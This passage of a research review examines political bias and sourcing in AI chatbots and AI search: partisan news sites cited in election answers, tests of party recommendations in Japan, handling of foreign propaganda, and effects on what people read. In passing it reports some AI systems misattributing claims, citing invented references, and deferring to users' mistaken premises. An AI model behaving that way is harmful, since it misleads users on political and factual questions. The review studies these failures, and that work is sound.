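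The models also favored left-leaning authors on Twitter/X, the only platform where the team could estimate authors' politics. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the available posts but about 27% of the posts the models chose, while right-leaning authors' share fell from 43.4% to about 39%. Right-leaning authors still had the largest share of any group with known politics, although Pagan and colleagues write that the models inverted the platform's political makeup.

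The models received only the text of each post, so they can't have used the authors' names or profiles. This differs from the AllSides test, in which outlets' names caused much of the preference. Here, left-leaning authors may have written more of the kinds of post that the models favor. The bias almost disappeared when the prompt specified popular posts, which suggests that prompt wording can greatly affect the bias.

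These results come from models available in December 2025 and January 2026. The study did not include Grok, which X uses to rank its feeds. Real feeds also use likes, replies and each person's history, which could strengthen the bias or cancel it.

### What counts as neutral

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they define a neutral answer. A neutral answer could be one that gives each side equal space, one that matches the best evidence, or one that people on both sides consider fair. On many questions, the same answer can meet all three definitions, but not on this one from a September 2026 test: "How many noncitizens do you think vote in Ohio elections without getting caught?"

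The question is one of several with a misleading premise in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The study tested six companies' default models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Grok 4.3. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* that when questions had a misleading premise, the chatbots refuted it in 91% of their English answers and supported it in about 1%.

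Three possible answers to the Ohio question show how the standards conflict. The last column is a guess, because nobody has asked raters about these answers:

| Answer | Equal space | Agreement with evidence | Approval from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph argues that many noncitizens vote, and one that hardly any do | Passes | Fails, because known cases are rare | Uncertain |
| Investigations have found very few cases, and there is no good evidence of a large hidden number | Fails | Passes | Probably fails with people who believe the premise |
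| Only citizens may vote in Ohio, and the state should enforce the law | Passes, since neither side's case gets any space | Contains nothing false but does not answer the question | Probably passes |

Giving each side equal space is easy to check and doesn't require a company to decide what is true, but it rewards anyone who invents a second side to a settled question. Judging answers by their agreement with evidence avoids that problem, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue does this when it counts a refutation as a success. Someone must still decide which evidence to trust, and the argument over NewsGuard shows how quickly that becomes political. Evidence also can't settle questions of value, such as how much inconvenience to voters is acceptable to prevent a few illegal votes.

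Measuring approval from both sides lets the public help decide what counts as fair, but it can reward vague answers like the third one. Personalization makes the measure even less reliable, because a chatbot might please both groups by telling Republicans that noncitizen voting is common and Democrats that it is rare. To test approval fairly, researchers therefore have to show both groups the same text.

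OpenAI and Anthropic combine the standards by asking for accurate facts and for several viewpoints where people legitimately disagree. This sensible approach requires deciding which parts of a question are open to disagreement. How many noncitizens vote is a question of fact, while whether Ohio should require proof of citizenship is partly a question of values. A good answer would treat the two differently, but a grader that treats both as matters of opinion would penalize it for giving only one side of the factual question.

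## Partisan sites posing as local news

Some websites look like local newspapers but exist to promote a party or a candidate. Journalists call them "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University has studied Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 such sites that claims to fill a void in local news. Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026 that Metric Media had used public records requests to target Democratic politicians. Other pink slime networks favor Democrats.

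Before the 2026 midterms, two investigations found that chatbots cite sites like these in answers about elections. Both were small and used questions about races that the sites cover. They show that this happens but give only a rough idea of how often.

### Seven chatbots and twelve sites

NewsGuard published its audit in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), its analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. They collected 168 answers, or 24 per chatbot, and 48.2% cited at least one partisan site:

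| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

With so few answers, most of this ranking could be due to chance. Copilot and Perplexity are one answer ahead of Claude. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok, so only the gap between the top and the bottom is reasonably certain.

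The choice of prompts matters more than the sample size. NewsGuard built its prompts around twelve known sites, so the chatbots probably had a partisan site to find in most cases. A voter who asks about a randomly chosen race may see such sites much less often. The Senate study asked the same open question about every race, and the news outlets the models cited most were all large national ones. The wording of NewsGuard's prompts could also affect the results a lot, but Novaknown doesn't give it.

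Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard found that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots are biased toward left-leaning sites. If the progressive networks published three times as many articles as the conservative ones, a chatbot that selected articles at random would produce about the same ratio.

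Only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site identified it as partisan. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

In Alaska, readers can't easily tell from a site's name whether it is partisan. American Independent Media runs the *Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs the *Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent* is an unrelated local news outlet. Models may also misjudge these sites, since they tend to treat sources as more reliable when their names resemble those of familiar outlets. The *Juneau Independent* had reported in August who was behind both sites, so a chatbot that looked them up could have told its users.

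NewsGuard profits from concern about this problem. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and when it announced its own news chatbot, it cited false claims it had found in rival products. Anyone with the chatbots' answers could check whether they cite a particular site, so NewsGuard's financial interest matters more for its decisions about which sites to call partisan and which questions to ask. Politico did not repeat the test independently.

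### A network that promotes Democrats

The second investigation, by the American public radio organization NPR, came out on October 30, four days before the election. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23, once each. ChatGPT cited the same network of sites, which mostly promotes Democrats, in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited the sites, though it declined to answer seven times. The sites did not appear in Google's AI Overviews or on its first page of results.

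When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. A site that covers only one candidate is poor evidence for a comparison, though his plan may have been the most detailed.

The *Beacon* is one of ten supposed local news sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight linked them to a larger group of 37 sites, which also promote candidates for state and local office and, in a few cases, for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. NPR noted that most of the sites are openly partisan, but it could not find out who runs them. The Democrats' House campaign committee denied any involvement, and one promoted candidate, JoAnna Mendoza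 of Arizona, said she did not know who was behind the sites. Since nearly all the candidates are Democrats, the test can't show whether ChatGPT would treat a Republican network differently.

Google's clean result may be partly due to an earlier cleanup. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on the first page of Google's results, ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation in that case and taken "swift action". This may also have improved Gemini's answers, because Google builds its AI features on its search rankings.

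OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites "a range of sources so people can explore and make their own judgements", and that it acts on problems when people report them. After that reply, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time. Only some of the answers repeated the claim about McCann's plan. The citation was therefore repeatable, but five runs of one query provide little evidence about the other 36 queries.

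### A party newspaper in Japan

Partisan material may also have an advantage in chatbot answers because it is free. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) argue this about the Japanese Communist Party. The party openly owns the daily newspaper *Akahata*, but the paper's website looks like an ordinary newspaper's.

Between February 2 and 8, 2026, the last week of Japan's election campaign, the researchers sent 36,300 prompts in Japanese to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, all with web search. Each prompt described an invented voter and asked which of eleven parties to support. Most prompts also gave the voter's opinion on one of twelve issues.

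When the voter gave no opinion, the models recommended the Communists at most 7.3% of the time. When the voter opposed changing Japan's pacifist constitution, the chance of that recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning views on defense spending and a proposed espionage law also had large effects, but a wish to cut the sales tax on food had almost none. The Communists hold about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, and on every issue at least one other party shared their left-leaning position. Matching voters to policies therefore can't explain why the models chose the Communists so often.

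The researchers blame the information available to the models. The Communist Party's site is open to everyone, while Japan's major newspapers ask AI crawlers not to access their sites. In 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party websites, mainly the Communist Party's, were the most cited kind of source. Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, adds that companies have made models avoid the appearance of bias to the point that they repeat parties' claims without evaluating them. (He discloses paid advisory work for Meta and Forum AI.) APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford University, goes further, stating that the sources models can access drive the results.

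The study's own data don't support that conclusion. The Grok models relied mainly on national newspapers, especially *Nikkei*, yet they had the strongest tendency to recommend the Communists to voters who opposed changing the constitution. The tendency also survived when the researchers turned web search off. On March 17, after the election, they tested newer models both ways and measured how much a left-leaning opinion raised the chance of a Communist recommendation:

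| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Which pages are open on a given day can't affect a model that isn't searching. Open access may still matter for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the effect was much weaker in both without search. It could also work through training data, if crawlers collected more of *Akahata* than of its commercial rivals, but the study didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that models associate these causes more strongly with the Communists than with smaller parties. The prompt also always listed the Communists before two other left-wing parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, and models often favor earlier options.

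Miyazaki and Hall also asked models to label 30 web pages as news or public relations. The models almost always recognized newspapers and broadcasters as news, but their labels for party pages varied greatly. In the most extreme case, a model called a party page news in more than 90 of 100 runs, but most party pages hardly ever received that label. The researchers accept that calling *Akahata* news isn't clearly an error, because it publishes articles and signed editorials like any other newspaper.

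### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better in an earlier test of false claims from Russia, China and Iran. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. In mid-July, they put the 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

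The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results failed to challenge the claims more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they addressed.

The scoring was generous to search engines, because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But one of the four search engines was Russian, which may have raised the average failure rate, so the chatbots' lead over Google alone could be smaller. Google also objected that such queries are rare.

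An overall pass or fail grade can hide important details of an answer. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

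### Why chatbots can do well on one and badly on the other

The propaganda test scored whether an answer was true, while the tests of fake local news counted citations. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did, even though the chatbots usually rejected the false claims. Similarly, an answer that cites the *Kalamazoo Beacon* may contain no false statement. The question of why Ukraine bombed a monastery also includes a claim that a chatbot can check, unlike the question of which candidates care about affordability.

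The amount of independent coverage probably also matters. Reporters from many countries cover the war in Ukraine, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim in the test. A city council candidate may have no coverage except a campaign site and a partisan site that supports the candidate and poses as a newspaper. Suppose a partisan site has 16 articles about a candidate, and a chatbot picks six pages at random from all those about the race. If there are 200 independent pages, the chance that it picks at least one partisan article is about 37%. If there are only four, the same random selection always includes at least two partisan articles.

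Several findings fit this explanation. NPR's test included five Michigan city council candidates covered by one of the network's sites, and ChatGPT cited that site for all five. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, and attributes the gap to the dominance of Chinese state media in Mandarin. This comparison is weaker evidence because models' training may also differ between the two languages.

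Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, however, because Google's first page had other results for the same 37 questions. Differences in search indexes and spam filters must account for some of the gap between ChatGPT and Google. Partisan sites also competed for a place in answers about Alaska's Senate race, a toss-up that attracted national attention. But even a well-covered race may have few independent articles on a narrow question, such as whose plan for lower prices is the most detailed.

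A better test would ask several chatbots and an ordinary search engine the same questions about hundreds of races, after counting the independent articles that address each question. If a shortage of independent coverage is the main cause, citations of partisan sites should become rarer as that count rises, whichever party the sites support. If ChatGPT still cited partisan sites more often than Google did where independent coverage was plentiful, the main cause would be how ChatGPT finds and selects pages.

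## How reading through a chatbot can narrow what people see

Suppose a city has capped rents, and a resident who dislikes the cap asks a chatbot, "Why do rent caps fail?" The chatbot searches for much the same words, reads a few pages and writes one answer. The resident believes it and opens none of the links. A small newspaper that reported one of the facts in the answer gets no visit, so it earns no advertising money from this reader. After a few years of this, the newspaper drops its housing reporter, and later answers about rents have less reporting to draw on.

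People who worry that AI search narrows the news usually have some version of this chain in mind. The evidence is good for some links and missing for others:

| Link in the chain | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| People's questions lean towards what they already believe | Observational, plus a small experiment in which chat increased the lean |
| A leaning question produces a leaning answer, which shifts beliefs | Experimental |
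| Citations raise trust, even when they are wrong | Experimental |
| People click less when they see an AI answer | Experimental and observational |
| Publishers lose visitors as a result | Observational |
| Smaller outlets lose the most and produce less | Conjecture |
| Later answers have less reporting to draw on | Conjecture |

Researchers have tested these links separately, with different people and products, so the chain as a whole could be weaker than its best-supported parts.

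### Questions that lean

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects, such as crime rates and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search to learn more. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the searches leaned one way. The direction of the lean correlated only weakly with the person's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

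Few people do this on purpose. When 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, but only 8% said they wanted to confirm what they believed. The same habit appears in real searches. Between the November 2020 US election and the inauguration, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won", with a correlation of 0.53 across states.

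A conversation may bring out more of this than a search box does. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a disputed subject, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used a web search page, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each subject, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favor, 20 against and nine neutral. The researchers then measured how far each person's questions leaned:

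Lean = (questions on the person's own side − questions on the other side) ÷ all questions

A second experiment added 148 people, whose chatbot took either their side or the opposite one without telling them. The essays have a lean too, calculated from their sentences. The last column shows how much more people agreed with a new article on their own side than with one on the other side, on a five-point scale:

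| System | People | Lean of questions | Lean of essays | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 40 | 1.5% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot, no links | 38 | 15.0% | 34.8% | 1.79 |
| Neutral chatbot, with links | 37 | 16.2% | 34.8% | 1.89 |
| Chatbot on the person's side | 73 | 42.9% | 51.7% | 2.44 |
| Chatbot on the other side | 75 | 12.3% | 15.6% | 1.51 |

The usual measure of such effects is Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Neutral chatbots differed from web search in how far people's questions leaned, with a d of 0.76 when the chatbot gave no links and 0.60 when it did. These are fairly large effects, but each person asked only three or four questions, so a lean of 15% amounts to about half a question.

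Some of that gap may come from how people word their queries. One participant told the chatbot that American colleges were overpriced and greedy. In a search box, the same person might have entered "student debt forgiveness", which looks neutral even though the opinion behind it is the same. Web searchers could also be selective in choosing which articles to open. Of their clicks on articles that took a side, about 58% went to articles they agreed with. Chatbot users spent about 60% of their reading time on answers they agreed with, so by that comparison the two groups were about equally selective.

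People who used the neutral chatbots wrote essays and stated opinions much like those of people who used web search. But they showed a wider gap in how much they agreed with each of the two new articles, which is the best sign in this experiment that chat hardens views.

A chatbot that took the person's side had much stronger effects. People's questions leaned nearly three times as much as with a neutral chatbot (d = 1.01), and they rated it as hardly more biased than the neutral one. Commercial products are probably much closer to the neutral version. In the Princeton test, ChatGPT's memory moved answers only slightly towards the user's party.

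### From a leaning question to a changed belief

To test whether the wording of a search changes beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people exact phrases to type into Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of the words they had typed. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. Because the assignment was random, the search results must have caused the difference.

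The researchers then showed 774 people answers from GPT-3.5 to the same kinds of query. The effect was about 0.5 for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. Compared with Google's results, these answers had the same effect for gas prices, a larger one for crime and a much smaller one for nuclear energy. Slanted questions are therefore a problem in AI search, but these results don't suggest that the problem is worse there than in ordinary search.

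Narrow wording also explains only a little of why people keep their beliefs. In another study, 751 people searched Google about caffeine, using either their own words or a balanced phrase supplied by the researchers. When one person started out one point more positive about caffeine than another, 0.64 points of that gap remained after they searched in their own words, and 0.55 points remained after they used the balanced phrase.

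Newer AI systems can still follow a user's mistake. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which models were given a wrong hypothesis before searching an artificial collection with equal evidence on both sides. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. Correct hints from the user generally raised accuracy, so the models seem to defer to the user's suggestions, whether right or wrong. Chatbots may handle well-known falsehoods in the news better, since they refuted most of the misleading premises in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election questions.

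Just reading a one-sided summary can also shift people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's view by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether it stressed benefits or harms. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the summary would be closer to its view than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

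Summaries about harms also changed people's support for policies, but summaries about benefits did not reliably change it. The researchers wrote each summary to take one side, so the experiment shows the effect a slanted summary can have but does not measure how often Google displays one.

### Citations and trust

A reader could catch a slanted or mistaken answer by checking its sources. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links can raise trust even when readers don't check them. They showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI search had given in January 2024 to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, immigration and inflation. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

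People trusted the same text less when they believed that AI had written it. Adding references raised their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and the increase did not differ significantly when a reference was broken or invented. The researchers replaced only one reference per answer, in seven of the nine tasks, and left the other two tasks unchanged because Google's own answers already contained invented references. One bad link among several good ones is hard to spot, so the result doesn't mean that people would trust an answer whose links were all false.

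The effect also varied by subject. References raised trust significantly for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. On the most familiar partisan disputes, people may judge an answer before they look at its links.

### Fewer clicks

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

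These figures are observational, and searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when the clocks change may not need to visit a website, unlike someone who types "bbc". Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so its records may not match what some people saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same 8% and 15%, acknowledges that such data can't show what caused the difference.

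An experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since shown that AI Overviews cause much of the drop in clicks on ordinary results. For the experiment, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. On searches for which Google produced an Overview, this group clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results, compared with 0.38 for people who saw Google's normal page, so the Overviews cut these clicks by 38%. On other searches, the groups behaved alike.

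The fall is somewhat smaller than Pew's 8% and 15% would suggest, which is to be expected if some of Pew's gap came from differences in the kinds of search. People who saw Overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more often, and they were no more satisfied with their searches. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen give a slightly higher estimate of 39.8% and add that people who did click through didn't stay longer on the sites they visited. That contradicts Google's argument that Overviews send publishers fewer but better visits.

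Both studies cover all kinds of searches, and only a small part of those are about news. In Pew's data, news sites made up 5% of the links in both summaries and ordinary results. Google also leaves AI Overviews off many searches about breaking news, so a newspaper's loss could be well below 38%.

### From lost clicks to lost reporting

Publishers' own figures show that search traffic has fallen. Xu and colleagues at Washington University cite a survey in which large publishers reported a median year-over-year fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it then cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the loss of search traffic.

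These cases are weak evidence about AI. The figure for Business Insider's decline starts two years before Google launched AI Overviews, and a publisher that has to explain layoffs may prefer to blame Google. The cases also involve large publishers, but if the chain holds, small outlets should suffer most. The closest evidence on that point concerns Perplexity, where the clicks lost by blocked sites seemed to go mainly to other large sites.

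The last two links are still conjecture. Testing them would require records of what small newsrooms published before and after their AI-exposed traffic fell, and a comparison group of newsrooms whose readers rarely use search. Local newspapers were shrinking long before chatbots, so any extra effect is hard to detect.

### Evidence that AI answers broaden reading

A large experiment on actual news readers suggests the opposite. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the *Washington Post*'s website between October 1 and November 7, 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, while others saw the same list below an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles.

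The researchers sorted what each person consumed into topics and calculated an effective number of topics, which works like the effective number of outlets. The number of topics rose from 4.58 per reader to 5.55 with AI answers. The ten most popular topics' share of an average reader's consumption fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. Readers also had more in common, as consumption of the most widely read topics rose by 69%.

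Most of this comes from how the study counts an answer. If the page displayed an AI answer, the study counted the reader as having seen its topics, even if the reader didn't read it. The researchers inferred those topics from the articles the answer cited. When they counted only the articles that people opened, the range of topics per reader did not differ significantly between the groups. The share of readers who reached the most popular topics was 36.9% without AI answers and 35.1% with them. So AI answers showed readers more topics without significantly changing the variety of articles each reader opened.

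The experiment shows that AI answers don't always reduce reading. People opened 18% less per search but searched 29% more often, so overall they read 6% more from articles. Google's users did not search more in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so the increase in searching may depend on having an interested audience on a single newspaper's site. Lee and colleagues point out that a study of one newspaper can't show whether AI search narrows the choice of outlets.

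Studies disagree on whether people learn less from AI than from searching the web. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) had 194 people research topics such as school uniforms with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5-mini. The groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could list afterwards or how well they reasoned. But with fewer than 100 people per group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The paper cites experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 people, in which those who read AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web.

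AI summaries can also tone down slanted articles. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found less political bias and less negative language in summaries than in the original stories from 15 outlets. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that AI changes to articles made partisans more receptive to news from the other side, though the changes worked less well than the models predicted. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-4.1 that posed as a partisan. Conversations that defied expectations, such as those in which an opponent agreed with the participant, reduced polarization. These results show what AI can do when it is designed for the purpose, which ordinary news answers are not.

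People who don't use a chatbot for news rarely read a wide and balanced range of sources. In the British data from 2017, people who went straight to news sites had the most concentrated news diets. Chatbots also sent a larger share of their visitors to sites rated near the center than ordinary search did. A partisan who gets most news from one website might well see better and more varied sources through ChatGPT. But these comparisons are between different groups of people, so they can't show what happens when a particular reader switches to a chatbot.

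The effect of switching must also depend on which chatbot people use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that four major chatbots differ in when they search, how they word their searches and, as the citation audits also found, which sites they favor.

### Remedies for readers

Several experiments have tested ways to help people ask better questions or judge answers more carefully:

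| Remedy | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search a second time | 130 | Final beliefs stayed as close to the original ones as after one search |
| Before searching, imagine the results of the opposite search | 431 | The gap between people who searched for benefits and for risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 |
| Read an explanation of how AI search works | Part of a sample of 4,927 | No average effect on trust |

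Leung and Urminsky ran the first two tests, on caffeine, and Li and Aral ran the third. Searching again fails because people tend to bring the same assumptions to the second search. Imagining the opposite search roughly halved the effect, but few people will do that unprompted every time they look something up. The explanation in the third test came from Google's own description of its product, and it raised trust among people without a college degree, which is a problem if the answer is mistaken.

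Warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning helped people resist model output meant to change their minds. News answers usually aren't meant to persuade, so the warning might help less when someone asks about a rent cap.

### Remedies for products

The most promising change to the answers themselves is to make them broader than the question. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on ChatGPT and had 793 people ask them how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered several perspectives in the same number of words. People who used the second had more positive beliefs afterward (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. In a similar test, mixing balanced results into an ordinary search about caffeine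 also shifted people's beliefs.

That is good evidence that broader answers have little downside for users. It's weaker evidence that they bring people together, because the researchers measured a change in the average, not whether people with opposite beliefs moved closer. They also chose topics on which people are fairly willing to change their minds. Arguing with the user works less well. Sharma and colleagues' chatbot that argued against users' views led to more balanced essays but hardly changed the questions people asked.

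*The Rise of AI Search* proposes three further changes: a link from each claim to the passage that supports it, badges on claims that reputable sources dispute, and quotas to ensure a range of reliable sources. The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others.

Chatbots could link each claim to the exact passage that supports it, but the experiments tested only ordinary references. Precise links would make checking easier and expose claims that have no support in the pages a chatbot found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* shows that such claims are a real problem. But people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were bad, and the users Pew studied almost never clicked one. Unless the company itself checks the links, they could mainly make the chatbot's mistakes more credible.

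Li and Aral highlighted in orange the statements in chatbot answers that conflicted with other evidence online. The highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share. People also spent less time on the answers, which had no source links, so the test couldn't measure whether a warning would send readers to the sources. These experiments have not yet tested a badge that names the two sides of a dispute, or its effect on political news.

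**Source labels and quotas.** None of these experiments put a label such as "partisan" or "state-controlled" beside a source in an AI answer, and *The Rise of AI Search* proposes quotas without testing them. Both could cause problems. Someone has to decide which outlets are reliable or partisan, which would bring the dispute over NewsGuard into every answer. In the Hamburg study, simply asking ChatGPT for a broad mix of sources led it to add some hyper-partisan sites. Making a model read more widely also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures*, when models were told to look for opposing evidence, the number of opposing sources they opened and their accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions.

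Removing AI Overviews is the bluntest remedy for publishers and the only one with strong experimental support. It brought back the lost clicks, and users were just as satisfied. Agarwal and Sen doubt that letting publishers opt out would have the same effect, because an Overview based on other sites would still appear and readers would still stop there. Licensing could replace some lost income, but they expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones, which might concentrate sources further. They suggest much more prominent links, which remain untested. The Overview's position may matter as much, since the lost clicks came mainly from pages where it was at the very top.
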